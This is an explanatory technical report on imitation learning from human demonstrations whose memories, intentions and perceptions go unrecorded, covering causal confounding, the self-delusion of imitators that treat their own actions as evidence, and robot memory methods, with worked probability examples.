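# Imitating humans whose memories, intentions and perceptions are not recorded

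## What does a recording of human behaviour leave out?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving or handling objects with a robot arm, where good performance is hard to define but a person can demonstrate it. The recording is always partial. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of self-driving cars, which learn from cameras and laser scanners, while human drivers also use sound, especially in dangerous situations. If a driver brakes on hearing a horn and the dataset holds only video, a system that learns from it may link the braking to something that merely happened to be in view.

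AI safety researchers care about this because, in some proposals, the reason to trust a system is that it behaves as a human would. If the system copies people without the information they acted on, that reason may not hold in cases where the information mattered.

### Policies, histories and cloning

The demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert", is the person whose behaviour is recorded, though in some experiments it is a program. The imitator is the learned system that later acts in the demonstrator's place. At each step t, the recording contains an observation o_t, such as a camera frame, and the action a_t that followed it. A trajectory is one complete run of observations and actions. The recorded history h_t is everything in the trajectory before a_t, which includes every observation up to and including o_t and every earlier action.

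A policy is a rule that turns information into a probability for each possible action. The imitator's policy, π(a | h), can use only the recorded history h, or part of it. The demonstrator's policy, π_E(a | h, u), also uses the hidden state u, which is anything that affects the action but is missing from the recorded history.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train an imitator, treats the whole task as prediction. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write its basic form as finding the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a_t | o_t) over the data, and so makes the recorded actions most probable. The sum has no term for whether the actions succeeded or why the demonstrator took them. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the trained policy reproduces how often the demonstrator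 took each action after each observation, averaged over the hidden states that accompanied that observation.

Some of the information that seems to be missing is in the recording, but the imitator never receives it. Robot policies in wide use read only the latest one or two camera frames, whereas human demonstrators inevitably draw on earlier actions and observations, on preferences and on other unrecorded information, as Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues observe in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). *Chronos* (2026), which describes a robot system with a long memory, states formally that two histories can end in the same present observation but be followed by different actions from the demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues saw this problem in a simulated furniture-assembly task. A policy given two frames could not tell how long a pause had lasted or how often it had lined up a table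 leg, and the robot would hover and realign without ever inserting the leg.

Longer input helps when a recording leaves out the demonstrator's plans. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 demonstrations by a program with built-in pauses and hidden plans. The best policies, which read 12 to 20 frames, succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The difference is small because the best two-frame policy carried out six actions between observations, which gave it fewer chances to lose its place in the task.

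Lazzati and colleagues offer different evidence that people act on more than what they currently see. In 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, a model predicted the person's action best from the observation ten steps earlier. If people responded only to the current observation, it should have predicted their actions at least as well. But a reaction delay alone could explain much of this result, so it is better evidence that past observations affect actions than that plans or memories do.

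A recording can also contain details that the person could not perceive. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that people often sense far more than a robot does, but that a robot may record some things faster and more accurately than a person could.

### Three kinds of missing information

Information that never enters the recording does different kinds of damage depending on how it connects to the world.

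A private state affects the world only through the recorded actions. If someone steering a robot round a post goes left on a whim, the post and the floor are the same as if they had gone right. *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (2023), on robots that work alongside people, states the condition exactly. The human's action depends on the physical situation s and a latent state z, but once s and the actions of both human and robot are fixed, z has no further effect on the next situation or the reward. Zeng and colleagues used a program with states of this sort as a demonstrator. To mimic human hesitation, it drew small offsets to its path at the start of each run, waited a random number of steps (up to 16) before moving on, and repeated its alignment a random number of times.

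A world-linked state, such as the horn, also carries information about the world. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, although no ice is visible on the road. The ice also determines what will happen to a car that drives fast. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drone footage taken from above a highway, which shows every car's position and speed but not the tail lights that the drivers behind were watching.

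A recording can also leave out disturbances that neither the human nor the imitator observes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a quadcopter pilot in a persistent wind and a driver whose car has sticky brakes. The recorded action is the intended action plus the disturbance, so the data contain the heading the quadcopter took rather than the one the pilot wanted. If the wind changed at random from one step to the next, its effects would average out. But a persistent wind that pushes the quadcopter to the left also affects the next recorded heading, so the data show it turning left when it is already on the left. An imitator that copies this pattern strays further from the intended course than the pilot did.

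One task can contain several of these. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline pricing. The people who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and coming events, but they don't know at the time how operating costs, which also affect the final price, will fluctuate. Neither the demand information nor the costs are in the data. In a simulation of this market, a method that corrected only for the cost noise beat plain cloning but fell well short of one that handled both. They classify hidden variables by whether the demonstrator can see them, which puts a whim and an ice forecast in the same class even though the two are very different for an imitator.

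Memories and intentions can also be either private or world-linked. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a single hidden variable to represent a person's intention, emotional state or any other information the model lacks. This simplifies the mathematics but groups different cases together. A whim to turn left is private, but a plan to turn left because the road ahead is closed is world-linked, and an imitator that drives straight on will be blocked. Similarly, someone making tea may remember which of two identical cups they chose, which is private, or remember from last week that one of the cups leaks, which is world-linked.

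A hidden state is world-linked if learning it would change what one expects to happen next, given the same recorded situation and actions. Whether it does can depend on what one counts as an outcome. A taxi driver's knowledge of the destination doesn't affect the roads, but it determines whether a given left turn was a good one. Shao and colleagues created a similar case with simulated walking robots that had to match a changing target speed only the demonstrator could see. If success means reaching the target speed, the target is world-linked, even if it doesn't affect the physics.

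### Conditioning and intervening

Causal diagrams show these differences. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly helps determine the second. A whim has an arrow to the action, and the action has an arrow to the outcome. The diagram for the ice forecast also needs an arrow that bypasses the action, because the ice itself affects the outcome. A lasting wind has arrows to the present action and, because it moves the craft, to later situations and actions.

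An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded cause of both an action and something else that matters, such as a later observation or the outcome. The ice and the wind are both examples. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), conventional imitation methods assume there are no unobserved confounders, which is rarely true in realistic settings.

Ortega and colleagues use a diagram to show why confounders matter so much once a system starts to act. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The diagram has three variables, which are the arrangement (Θ), the demonstrator's choice of box (A) and the content of the opened box (O). An arrow runs from Θ to A because the demonstrator knows where the prize is and opens that box. Arrows also run from Θ and A to O. The recording contains A and O but leaves out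 Θ.

Suppose an onlooker sees the demonstrator open box 1. The onlooker should conclude that the prize is there. By Bayes' rule,

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = P(A = 1 | Θ = 1) · P(Θ = 1) / P(A = 1) = (1 · ½) / ½ = 1.

This is conditioning: the action counts as evidence about its causes. Now suppose that someone who has no idea where the prize is opens box 1. That is an intervention, written do(A = 1). It sets the action from outside and so removes the arrow from Θ to A, and the choice then carries no news about the arrangement. P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) stays at ½, and the chance of a prize is the average over both arrangements:

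P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½.

The two calculations use the same data, but one gives certainty and the other gives even odds. An imitator without access to Θ is in the second person's position whenever it acts. The two answers agree if Θ is recorded, because the action then gives no further information about it. They also agree about the outcome if the hidden state is a whim that affects the outcome only through the action.

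No amount of data can replace the causal diagram here. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the arrow ran from A to Θ, so that opening a box caused the prize to be in it, do(A = 1) would guarantee the prize, even though the recorded frequencies would be the same.

One can intervene on a situation as well as on an action, and intervening on the situation is the useful choice when there are disturbances. Swamy and colleagues contrast E[a | s], the average recorded action in situation s, with E[a | do(s)], the average action if someone had placed the demonstrator in s. Selecting the moments when the quadcopter was left of its line also selects moments of leftward wind, and the recorded headings include the effect of that wind. Placing the pilot in that situation would not select for any particular wind, so the average action would show what the pilot meant to do.

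### Three goals

Researchers who study imitation with hidden information have at least three goals, which often go by the same name. One is to recover the human's policy given the hidden state, π_E(a | h, u), which describes what the person would do if they heard the horn and if they did not. Another is to find the best policy for an agent that has only the record. A third is to match the human's results, using whatever actions achieve them.

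*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't. One of two doors hides gold, and the other hides a tiger. Finding the gold scores 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The demonstrator already knows, so they never listen and always score 10. An imitator trained by behavioural cloning learns to open each door half the time, as the demonstrator does, but without knowing where the gold is. It scores (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 on average. An imitator that listens first would score 9, ignoring any discount for delay.

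The human's policy (open the door with the gold) is easy to state but useless to an agent that does not know which door that is. The best policy for such an agent begins with a move that no demonstrator made, and it still does worse than the human's. A more practical example in the same paper is a fruit-picking robot without a sense of touch. People feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot would do best to look at fruit it is unsure about from all sides, which no demonstration shows. The robot also could not learn from the demonstrations alone that looking is worthwhile, so the paper's method needs a prior assumption about the penalty for exploring.

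"Best given the record" can mean either the most accurate prediction of the demonstrator's action or the choice that performs best. Shao and colleagues aim for the most accurate prediction that the history allows. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that cloning an informed teacher yields the average of the teacher's policy over all the situations the student cannot tell apart. In the tiger puzzle, that average is the coin flip, which is the most accurate prediction of the human but a terrible way to choose a door. The term "imitation gap" also has two meanings. Shao and colleagues use it for the demonstrator's expected performance minus the imitator's, which is 55 for the coin-flipper and 1 for the listener. Weihs and colleagues use it for a difference between the two policies, regardless of how it affects performance.

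Matching results can be easier than either of the other goals. An imitator that cannot hear the horn may still see the cars around it, and that can be enough. Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. An imitator that takes each action as often as the demonstrator did will then reproduce the distribution of outcomes, even if the outcomes are not recorded and nobody could calculate how any other policy would fare. In their opposite case, the imitator has to guess how a coin landed when only the demonstrator can see it. An analyst with the right records can calculate the success rate of every policy available to the imitator, but each is right only half the time, so none can match the demonstrator, who is always right.

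## Can an imitator reproduce a human whose memories and intentions it never sees?

An imitator can reproduce the behavior of a human whose memories and intentions it never sees if the hidden state is private and the imitator conditions on the full recorded history. If it also predicts perfectly, it will produce each recorded trajectory exactly as often as the human did. Real systems rarely come close to this, but the proof shows which missing information harms imitation.

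### Why the copy can be exact

Write a trajectory as τ = (o_1, a_1, …, o_T, a_T). The chain rule of probability splits its probability into one term for each event, given everything recorded before it:

P_E(τ) = P(o_1) · P_E(a_1 | h_1) · P_E(o_2 | h_1, a_1) · P_E(a_2 | h_2) · … · P_E(a_T | h_T).

The subscript E marks probabilities that hold while the demonstrator is in control. So far this assumes nothing about the hidden state u, which enters through averages. Each action term is

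P_E(a_t | h_t) = Σ_u π_E(a_t | h_t, u) · P_E(u | h_t).

Behavioural cloning on full histories learns the conditional policy, which is the demonstrator's policy averaged over the hidden states, with each state weighted by its probability given the record so far. This policy predicts the next action as if the demonstrator had taken all the past ones. The weights shift as actions accumulate. Once someone has started to steer a robot left round a post, most of the weight is on a plan to go left. An imitator that happens to start left and conditions on that action therefore keeps going left.

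Each observation term after the first is also an average:

P_E(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = Σ_u P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, u) · P_E(u | h_t, a_t).

If u is private, the first factor is the same for every u. The weights add up to 1, so the sum reduces to P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), which depends on the world and not on who is acting. If the imitator is in the same world and draws each action from P_E(a_t | h_t), its action terms match the human's, and its observation terms match because the world is the same. The two products are then equal for every trajectory. This is true even if the hidden state changes from step to step, as a running count does.

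The match holds only over many runs. A system that copied taxi drivers this way would head for each destination as often as the drivers did, but it could not tell which one the current passenger wants.

For a world-linked state, the step that removes u from the observation term fails. If u is a forecast of ice, the chance of a skid depends on u even when the recorded situation and the action are the same. The sum then depends on the weights P_E(u | h_t, a_t). When the human drives fast, that is a sign that no ice was forecast, but the same isn't true of the imitator, because the forecast had no influence on its driving. The imitator drives fast as often as the human did, but sometimes on ice, so it skids more.

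In the game with a prize in one of two boxes, the record "box 1, then prize" has probability ½ · 1 = ½ when the informed demonstrator plays and ½ · ½ = ¼ when the imitator does. The action term is the same in both products, and only the observation term differs. Ortega and colleagues likewise find that sampling from the predicted next action is safe if no hidden variable confounds actions and observations. Otherwise it can cause self-delusion, in which the imitator treats its own action as evidence of something only the demonstrator knew.

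### Three presses of a button

An example invented for illustration shows how much the recorded history matters. A human presses a button three times and then stops, and every camera frame looks the same. The count in the person's head is a private state. Each recording contains four decisions, which are three presses and a stop. A memoryless clone receives only the current frame, so it learns the overall proportions and presses with probability 3/4 at every step. The probability that it makes exactly three presses is

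(3/4)³ · 1/4 = 27/256 ≈ 10.5%.

A clone that doesn't receive its own past actions stops too early 57.8% of the time and presses too often 31.6% of the time, although it averages three presses, the same as the human. A clone that does receive them always succeeds. The human in the data always presses three times and then stops, so the recorded actions give the clone the same information as the human's count, which it never sees.

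### What breaks the result in practice

Ortega and colleagues note that a window of recent events can be a good substitute for the full history if it is long enough. If the button clone receives only its latest action, it makes exactly three presses with probability 4/27, or about 14.8%. The probability rises to 25% with its latest two actions and 100% with its latest three, so a window that is one action too short loses most of the benefit.

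Even a complete recording leaves out memories that formed before it began. Suppose someone tells the human beforehand to make either three or five presses, each half the time. A clone with the full history stops after three presses half the time and after five otherwise, which reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly. If the number was arbitrary, nothing is lost. But if today's machine needs that number of presses, the clone is right only half the time, while the human is always right. The memory is then world-linked, and a longer window cannot help because the recording never contained the information.

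Prediction is also imperfect, and errors add up over a long task. A button clone that chooses wrongly 5% of the time at each step makes all four decisions correctly 81% of the time. With 100 decisions, it would get them all right less than 1% of the time. Errors also lead to histories that the training data don't cover. If the clone presses a fourth time, no demonstration shows what to do next.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, measured this effect in a simulated robot that enters the code 1112134 on a grid of buttons. The buttons change places between runs, and the robot has to keep track of how many digits it has entered. Extra training in predicting the number of presses so far improved the network's count on demonstrations outside the training set. But on the robot's own runs, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.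 They attribute this to the number of possible histories growing exponentially with length, while demonstrations by skilled people cover few of them and include few recoveries from mistakes. *Workspace Models* (2026) likewise concludes that training on all past observations needs more data than robotics projects usually have.

### Do human demonstrations depend on the past?

If people acted only on what they currently saw, a clone would lose nothing by having no memory. The best-known early comparison of clones with and without memory is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), usually called robomimic. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained a memoryless clone and a recurrent one, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps, on demonstrations from three sources: a learning program saved at many stages of its training, one experienced person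 operating the robot remotely, and a group of six people of mixed skill. The table gives success rates for policies that received exact object positions.

| Task | Demonstrations from | Memoryless | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | Program | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Put a can in a bin | One person | 95.3% | 100% |
| Put a can in a bin | Six people | 86.0% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | One person | 78.7% | 84.0% |
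| Fit a square nut on a rod | Six people | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | One person | 17.3% | 71.3% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | Six people | 11.3% | 65.3% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | One person | 29.3% | 19.3% |

Memory helped with most of the human data, and on the nut task it helped much more when the demonstrations came from six people. One plausible reason is that the earlier part of a run shows whose style the policy is following. Memory did not help on the tool-hanging task when the policy was given exact positions, but with camera images, the recurrent clone succeeded in 67.3% of runs and the memoryless one in 20.0%.

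The contrast between human and machine data is weaker evidence than it looks. The program could solve only the two easiest tasks, so the comparison leaves out the tasks where memory mattered most for imitating human data. The program's demonstrations also came from a mixture of good and bad versions of it, so its earlier actions carried some information. A recurrent network can also use past positions to estimate speed, which has nothing to do with human memory. The study shows that history helps a machine imitate people, but not how much of the benefit comes from what the people remembered or intended.

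### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking is a simpler way to keep a robot to a plan. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy takes a new observation. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) analyses why this helps with human data. In the paper's model of the demonstrator, a hidden state such as a subgoal or a preference for one hand can last for many steps. The fifth action in a chunk has to fit the four before it, so a chunk contains a kind of memory even if the policy's input is a single frame. The drawback is that the robot cannot react to anything that happens until the policy takes its next observation.

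Chunking would only partly solve the button problem, because it makes a clone stick to a plan without helping it choose the right one. A clone that predicts all the remaining actions from one frame can't tell which of the four steps the frame comes from. Its first plan contains all three presses in 25% of runs, so it succeeds that often, compared with 10.5% without chunking.

Liu and colleagues tested the trade-off with a simulated demonstrator that moves along a line of eleven positions and pauses in the middle until it has spent five steps there. They trained clones that carried out between one and ten actions before observing their position again, and compared how often each clone and the demonstrator paused. When every move worked, the ten-action clone matched the demonstrator's pauses exactly. When moves failed 20% of the time, the five-action clone came closest, and at 40% the one-action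 clone did.

A simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place gave a similar result. Without noise, the robot succeeded in 64.0% of runs when it carried out whole chunks of actions and in 48.9% when it replanned at every step. Under the strongest noise, it succeeded in 13.0% of runs with whole chunks and 29.5% with replanning.

The method that gives the paper its name replans at every step by sampling many possible chunks and favouring those that agree with the chunk it chose one step earlier. It also favours chunks that resemble the output of a well-trained policy rather than a poorly trained one. On the block task, this raised the success rate of replanning to 54.4% without noise and 31.7% with the strongest noise. The method therefore recovers some of the consistency that replanning loses, but without noise it still does worse than finishing each chunk before replanning.

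### Robots with long memory

*LTM* (2026) tested a case close to the button example, in which a robot had to move a requested number of objects, from one to four, out of a box. The robot succeeded in 11.25% of trials without memory and 82.5% with a memory of the earlier interaction. Without memory, it tended to keep picking until the box held about as many objects as had remained on average during data collection, regardless of how many it had moved.

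Simply adding past frames to the input has often made robots perform worse. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Older imitators tended to rely too much on their past actions, but these policies relied on them far less than the human demonstrators did. The researchers therefore trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so it would retain information about the past. They tested it on four real-world tasks, including moving exactly two scoops of material. It succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy that received 16 past steps without the extra training almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

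*BPP* gives the policy the current frame and a few important past frames instead of the whole history. To pick the past frames, a separate vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks about once a second whether a relevant event has just happened, such as a drawer opening. On four real tasks, average success was 14.4% with only the current frame, 12.8% with a long history, 31.8% with past-action prediction and 53.6% with the selected frames. The selection helps because it leaves out failed attempts, so a robot that misses the sugar twice before filling its spoon gets the same input as in a demonstration where the spoon was filled on the first try.

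A written summary can do the same job over longer periods. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, combined a short video memory with a running text summary. One part of the system updates the summary and chooses the next subtask, and another moves the robot using recent frames. With this system, a robot could do kitchen tasks that needed up to fifteen minutes of memory. On simpler tests, a version without memory performed at chance, succeeding 25% of the time when it had to remember which of four drawers held an object and 50% of the time when it had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee. A plain list of past subtasks worked much worse than the summary. Human demonstrators usually pick up a bowl once, but a robot may try several times, which produces a list unlike any in the training data.

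The memory also has to contain the right kind of information. *M2AdaptVLA* (2026) describes a robot that remembers both images and the forces on its arm. It succeeded in 82.71% of trials across eight real tasks, compared with 51.25% for a rival system. When the task was to press buttons in a demonstrated order, two rival systems with visual memory succeeded 55% of the time, while two with force information always failed. On another task, the systems with force information did better. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) combines a compressed history with selected past images. This raised average success on four real tasks from 37.5% to 62.5%, mostly by helping the robot tell repeated steps apart, but the robot still lost track of objects when cups changed places. On the two memory tasks in *StateMem* (2026), a compact memory added 60 percentage points for covering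 and uncovering an object and 25 points for picking and counting.

Researchers disagree about whether such special designs are necessary. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that simply giving a policy a long history often works, with enough data and a suitable network. In one task, a robot had to put exactly two scoops of marshmallows in a bowl that already held an unknown number. A policy with 92 frames of history learned to do this reliably from 100 demonstrations. In other tasks, the robot moved a block to the centre and then back to where it started. Policies that managed the movements usually returned the block to the right place, so most failures came from poor handling rather than a lack of memory.

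This agrees with the proof, in which a longer history can only help when data are unlimited. *BPP* also provides some support. On a mug-swapping task, the policy with a long history caught up with the one that used selected frames once it had enough demonstrations. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much data people can collect in practice.

The strongest recent result comes from a model that did not learn the tasks by imitation. *RoboMME* (2026) is a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks that require memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra frames from the whole episode and let it choose each position of the robot's gripper. Without training on the benchmark, it succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes, including every episode of a task that required a set number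 of pick-ups. People scored 90.5%, but they used a different interface, in which they chose skills and a program carried them out. Among policies trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, the best on the public leaderboard scored 60.8%, and its developers reported 75.5% with nine times as much data.

These systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to memory alone. But the result shows that the recorded episodes contain enough information for nearly all of the tasks, so the policies trained on demonstrations fail for other reasons. Most of GPT-6-Astra's failures were in two tasks. One was to move a cube the way a video had shown. In all 23 failures on that task, the model described the demonstrated method correctly but finished with the gripper closed, when the benchmark required it to be open.

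## Why does an imitator mistake its own actions for evidence about the world?

The demonstrator acted on their hidden state, so the past actions in the recordings are good clues to it. Once the imitator is in control, the past actions in its history are its own, and they give it no information beyond what it had when it chose them. If it still treats them as clues to a hidden state that is linked to the world, it draws false conclusions about the world. Ortega and colleagues describe this as self-delusion.

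In a game where one box holds a prize and the other a frog, a model is trained on recordings of a player who knows which is which. The model picks a box at random and then becomes certain that the box holds the prize, even though half the time it holds the frog.

Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. The recordings give it no way to respond, because both possible arrangements now get a weight of zero. The frog rules out a prize in box 1, and the model's own choice rules out a prize in box 2, since the informed player would then never have opened box 1. A trained network would still produce some output, but the data don't determine what. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention doesn't rule out either arrangement by choosing, so it can infer from the frog that the prize is in box 2.

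The false certainty does harm when an agent predicts what will happen or has to act again, but it doesn't affect the first choice, which is a guess either way. Vuorio and colleagues point out that a self-driving car without the drivers' ice forecast could conclude from its own high speed that the road has no ice.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, explained the mistake with an example from statistics. A statistician fits a model to some data and uses it to generate an artificial dataset. She would never add the artificial data to the real data as evidence, because they only reflect what the model already contained. But if she feeds them to the real source and it produces new data in response, those new data are evidence. An agent's actions are like the artificial data, and the observations that follow are like the source's response.

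### One term in a formula

Suppose the hidden state u stays fixed during a run. The conditional and interventional policies then have the same form, an average of the demonstrator's policy over the possible hidden states:

π(a_t | h_t) = Σ_u π_E(a_t | h_t, u) · w(u | h_t).

They differ only in the weights w. The conditional policy, which behavioural cloning learns, uses

w_cond(u | h_t) ∝ P(u) · Π_{i<t} [ π_E(a_i | h_i, u) · P(o_{i+1} | h_i, a_i, u) ].

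The interventional policy uses

w_int(u | h_t) ∝ P(u) · Π_{i<t} P(o_{i+1} | h_i, a_i, u).

Here P(u) is the probability of u before the first action, and Π multiplies the terms for all earlier steps. ∝ means that one divides the results by their sum so the weights add up to 1. The second formula leaves out π_E(a_i | h_i, u), which is the probability that a demonstrator with hidden state u would have taken the past action.

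An imitator in control chooses a_i from h_i alone, so the probability of that choice is the same for every u and cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum. The interventional weights, which leave this factor out, are therefore correct for a history that the imitator produced. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) derive the same pair of formulas in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, and describe the conditional version as assuming that the demonstrator took every action so far and has only just handed over control.

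Leaving the term out does not always help. If the hidden state is private, observations give no information about it, and the interventional weights stay at P(u). Suppose a person arbitrarily chooses to press a button either three or five times. After a fourth press, the conditional policy puts all its weight on five and presses once more. The interventional policy still gives half its weight to three, but someone who meant to press three times would never make a fourth press, so that half of the average is undefined. An agent that imitates a person with both kinds of hidden state should stick to its own arbitrary choices but learn about the world only from observations.

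### A slot machine with five arms

Ortega and colleagues use a second example, in which the error can build up over many steps. It is a bandit problem, which models a choice between slot machine arms. In each run, one of five equally likely arms is the right one. The demonstrator knows which it is and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A pull succeeds with probability ¾ on the right arm and ¼ on any other. The imitator sees the past pulls and their results but is never told which arm is right.

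Suppose the imitator first pulls arm 1, and the pull fails. The conditional policy's weight on arm 1 becomes

(0.6 · ¼) / (0.6 · ¼ + 4 · 0.1 · ¾) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3.

The initial probabilities of 1/5 cancel. The interventional policy leaves out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, so its weight becomes

¼ / (¼ + 4 · ¾) = 1/13.

The failure therefore lowers the interventional policy's weight on arm 1, as it should, but raises the conditional policy's weight. A policy with weight w on an arm pulls it with probability 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w), so the conditional policy has about a 27% chance of pulling arm 1 again and the interventional policy about 14%. The same formulas give the other figures in the table.

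| Results so far, all from one arm | Conditional: weight on the arm | Conditional: chance of pulling it next | Interventional: weight on the arm | Interventional: chance of pulling it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 81.8% | 50.9% | 42.9% | 31.4% |
| One failure | 33.3% | 26.7% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Three failures | 66.7% | 43.3% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Five failures | 88.9% | 54.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

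The conditional weights are correct for the recordings but not for the imitator's own runs. If a recorded run begins with three failed pulls of the same arm, that arm is the right one two thirds of the time, because the demonstrator rarely pulls a wrong arm three times in a row. If one of the imitator's own runs begins the same way, the arm is right only once in 109 times, because the imitator's choices are no evidence that the arm is right and the three failures are strong evidence that it is wrong.

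Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty pulls for each policy. In one run, the conditional policy pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of the 20 pulls succeeded. In another it settled on a different wrong arm, and in the third on the right one. The interventional policy tried more arms early on, and in all three runs it chose the right arm for eight or nine of the last ten pulls. Six runs are only an illustration, but they fit the calculation.

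The interventional policy amounts to Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent draws one possible hidden state at random according to the current weights and acts as the demonstrator would in that state. Ortega and Braun (2008) prove in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* that such an agent eventually behaves as if it knew the true state, under two conditions. The first is a form of boundedness, related to the requirement that early events do not shape everything that follows. The second is that the right behaviour must be the same in any two hidden states that the agent cannot distinguish by observation.

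A network can also learn this kind of behaviour through prediction, if it predicts the best action rather than the next action in a recording. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a network that receives a set of past interactions and predicts the best action for a new situation, and shows that this can work as posterior sampling, a general form of Thompson sampling. *Vintix II* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in a larger model, whose range of likely actions narrowed steadily as it received more interactions. This training requires someone to supply the best actions for many tasks, which ordinary recordings of people do not provide.

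Even with the correct weights, the interventional policy does not explore well, because it only takes actions that the demonstrator would take in some hidden state. In the puzzle with the gold and the tiger, it therefore opens a door without listening first. Vuorio and colleagues also note that the policy may need many steps to identify the hidden state, and that an agent that explored deliberately could be faster.

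### When repetition sustains itself

The table shows that the conditional policy's weight on an arm can grow even while the arm keeps failing. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows when such an error lasts.

The log-odds of a wrong arm against the right one are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their weights. Each pull of the wrong arm adds ln(0.6 / 0.1) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79, because the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the right one. The result then adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if the pull succeeds and subtracts the same amount if it fails. A wrong arm fails three quarters of the time, so the feedback subtracts ½ · ln 3 ≈ 0.55 on average, and each pull still raises the wrong arm's log-odds by about 1.24 on average. Even a failed pull adds ln 6 − ln 3 = ln 2, which doubles the odds.

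This leaves out the imitator's pulls of other arms. An imitator that is nearly certain of a wrong arm still pulls the right arm 10% of the time, because it copies the demonstrator, who pulled each arm other than the right one that often. Those pulls count as evidence against the wrong arm. When they are included, past actions add (0.6 − 0.1) · 1.79 ≈ 0.90 to the wrong arm's log-odds at each step on average, and feedback removes (0.6 + 0.1) · 0.55 ≈ 0.38. The wrong arm still gains about 0.51 per step, so an imitator that has settled on it may never switch.

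The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let q be the probability that the demonstrator pulls the right arm, p the probability for each wrong arm, and f the reliability of the feedback, meaning the chance that the right arm succeeds and also the chance that a wrong arm fails. The wrong arm gains on average if

(q − p) · ln(q / p) > (q + p) · (2f − 1) · ln(f / (1 − f)).

When q is greater than p and f is above ½, this simplifies to

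q / p > f / (1 − f).

A false conclusion can sustain itself whenever the demonstrator's choice of an arm is stronger evidence for that arm than a success would be, as in the example, where 6 is greater than 3. If a success is stronger evidence, the right arm gains weight on average whatever the current weights are, and the imitator eventually finds it. A small change in the demonstrator's accuracy or the reliability of the feedback can therefore make a large difference to long-run success by changing which evidence is stronger.

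Swamy and colleagues found sharp transitions of this sort in simulations with five arms. They varied the demonstrator's error and the feedback error, and averaged 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each combination. The agent that treated its past actions as interventions matched the demonstrator in every combination where the feedback carried any information. The agent that treated its past actions as the demonstrator's matched the demonstrator in some combinations but failed in others close by. In one of the failures, it picked an arm at random, repeated it, and was right in only about one run in five. The simulation sometimes made the agents pull a different arm from the one they chose, but this forced exploration was not enough to correct the error.

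### Why a noisier demonstrator can be safer to copy

Under this rule, a more accurate demonstrator can be harder to copy. If the demonstrator always pulls the correct arm, a single pull in the recordings is conclusive evidence of which arm is correct. The imitator treats its own first pull the same way, so that pull, though random, fixes its weights permanently. It then repeats that arm forever and is correct in one run out of five.

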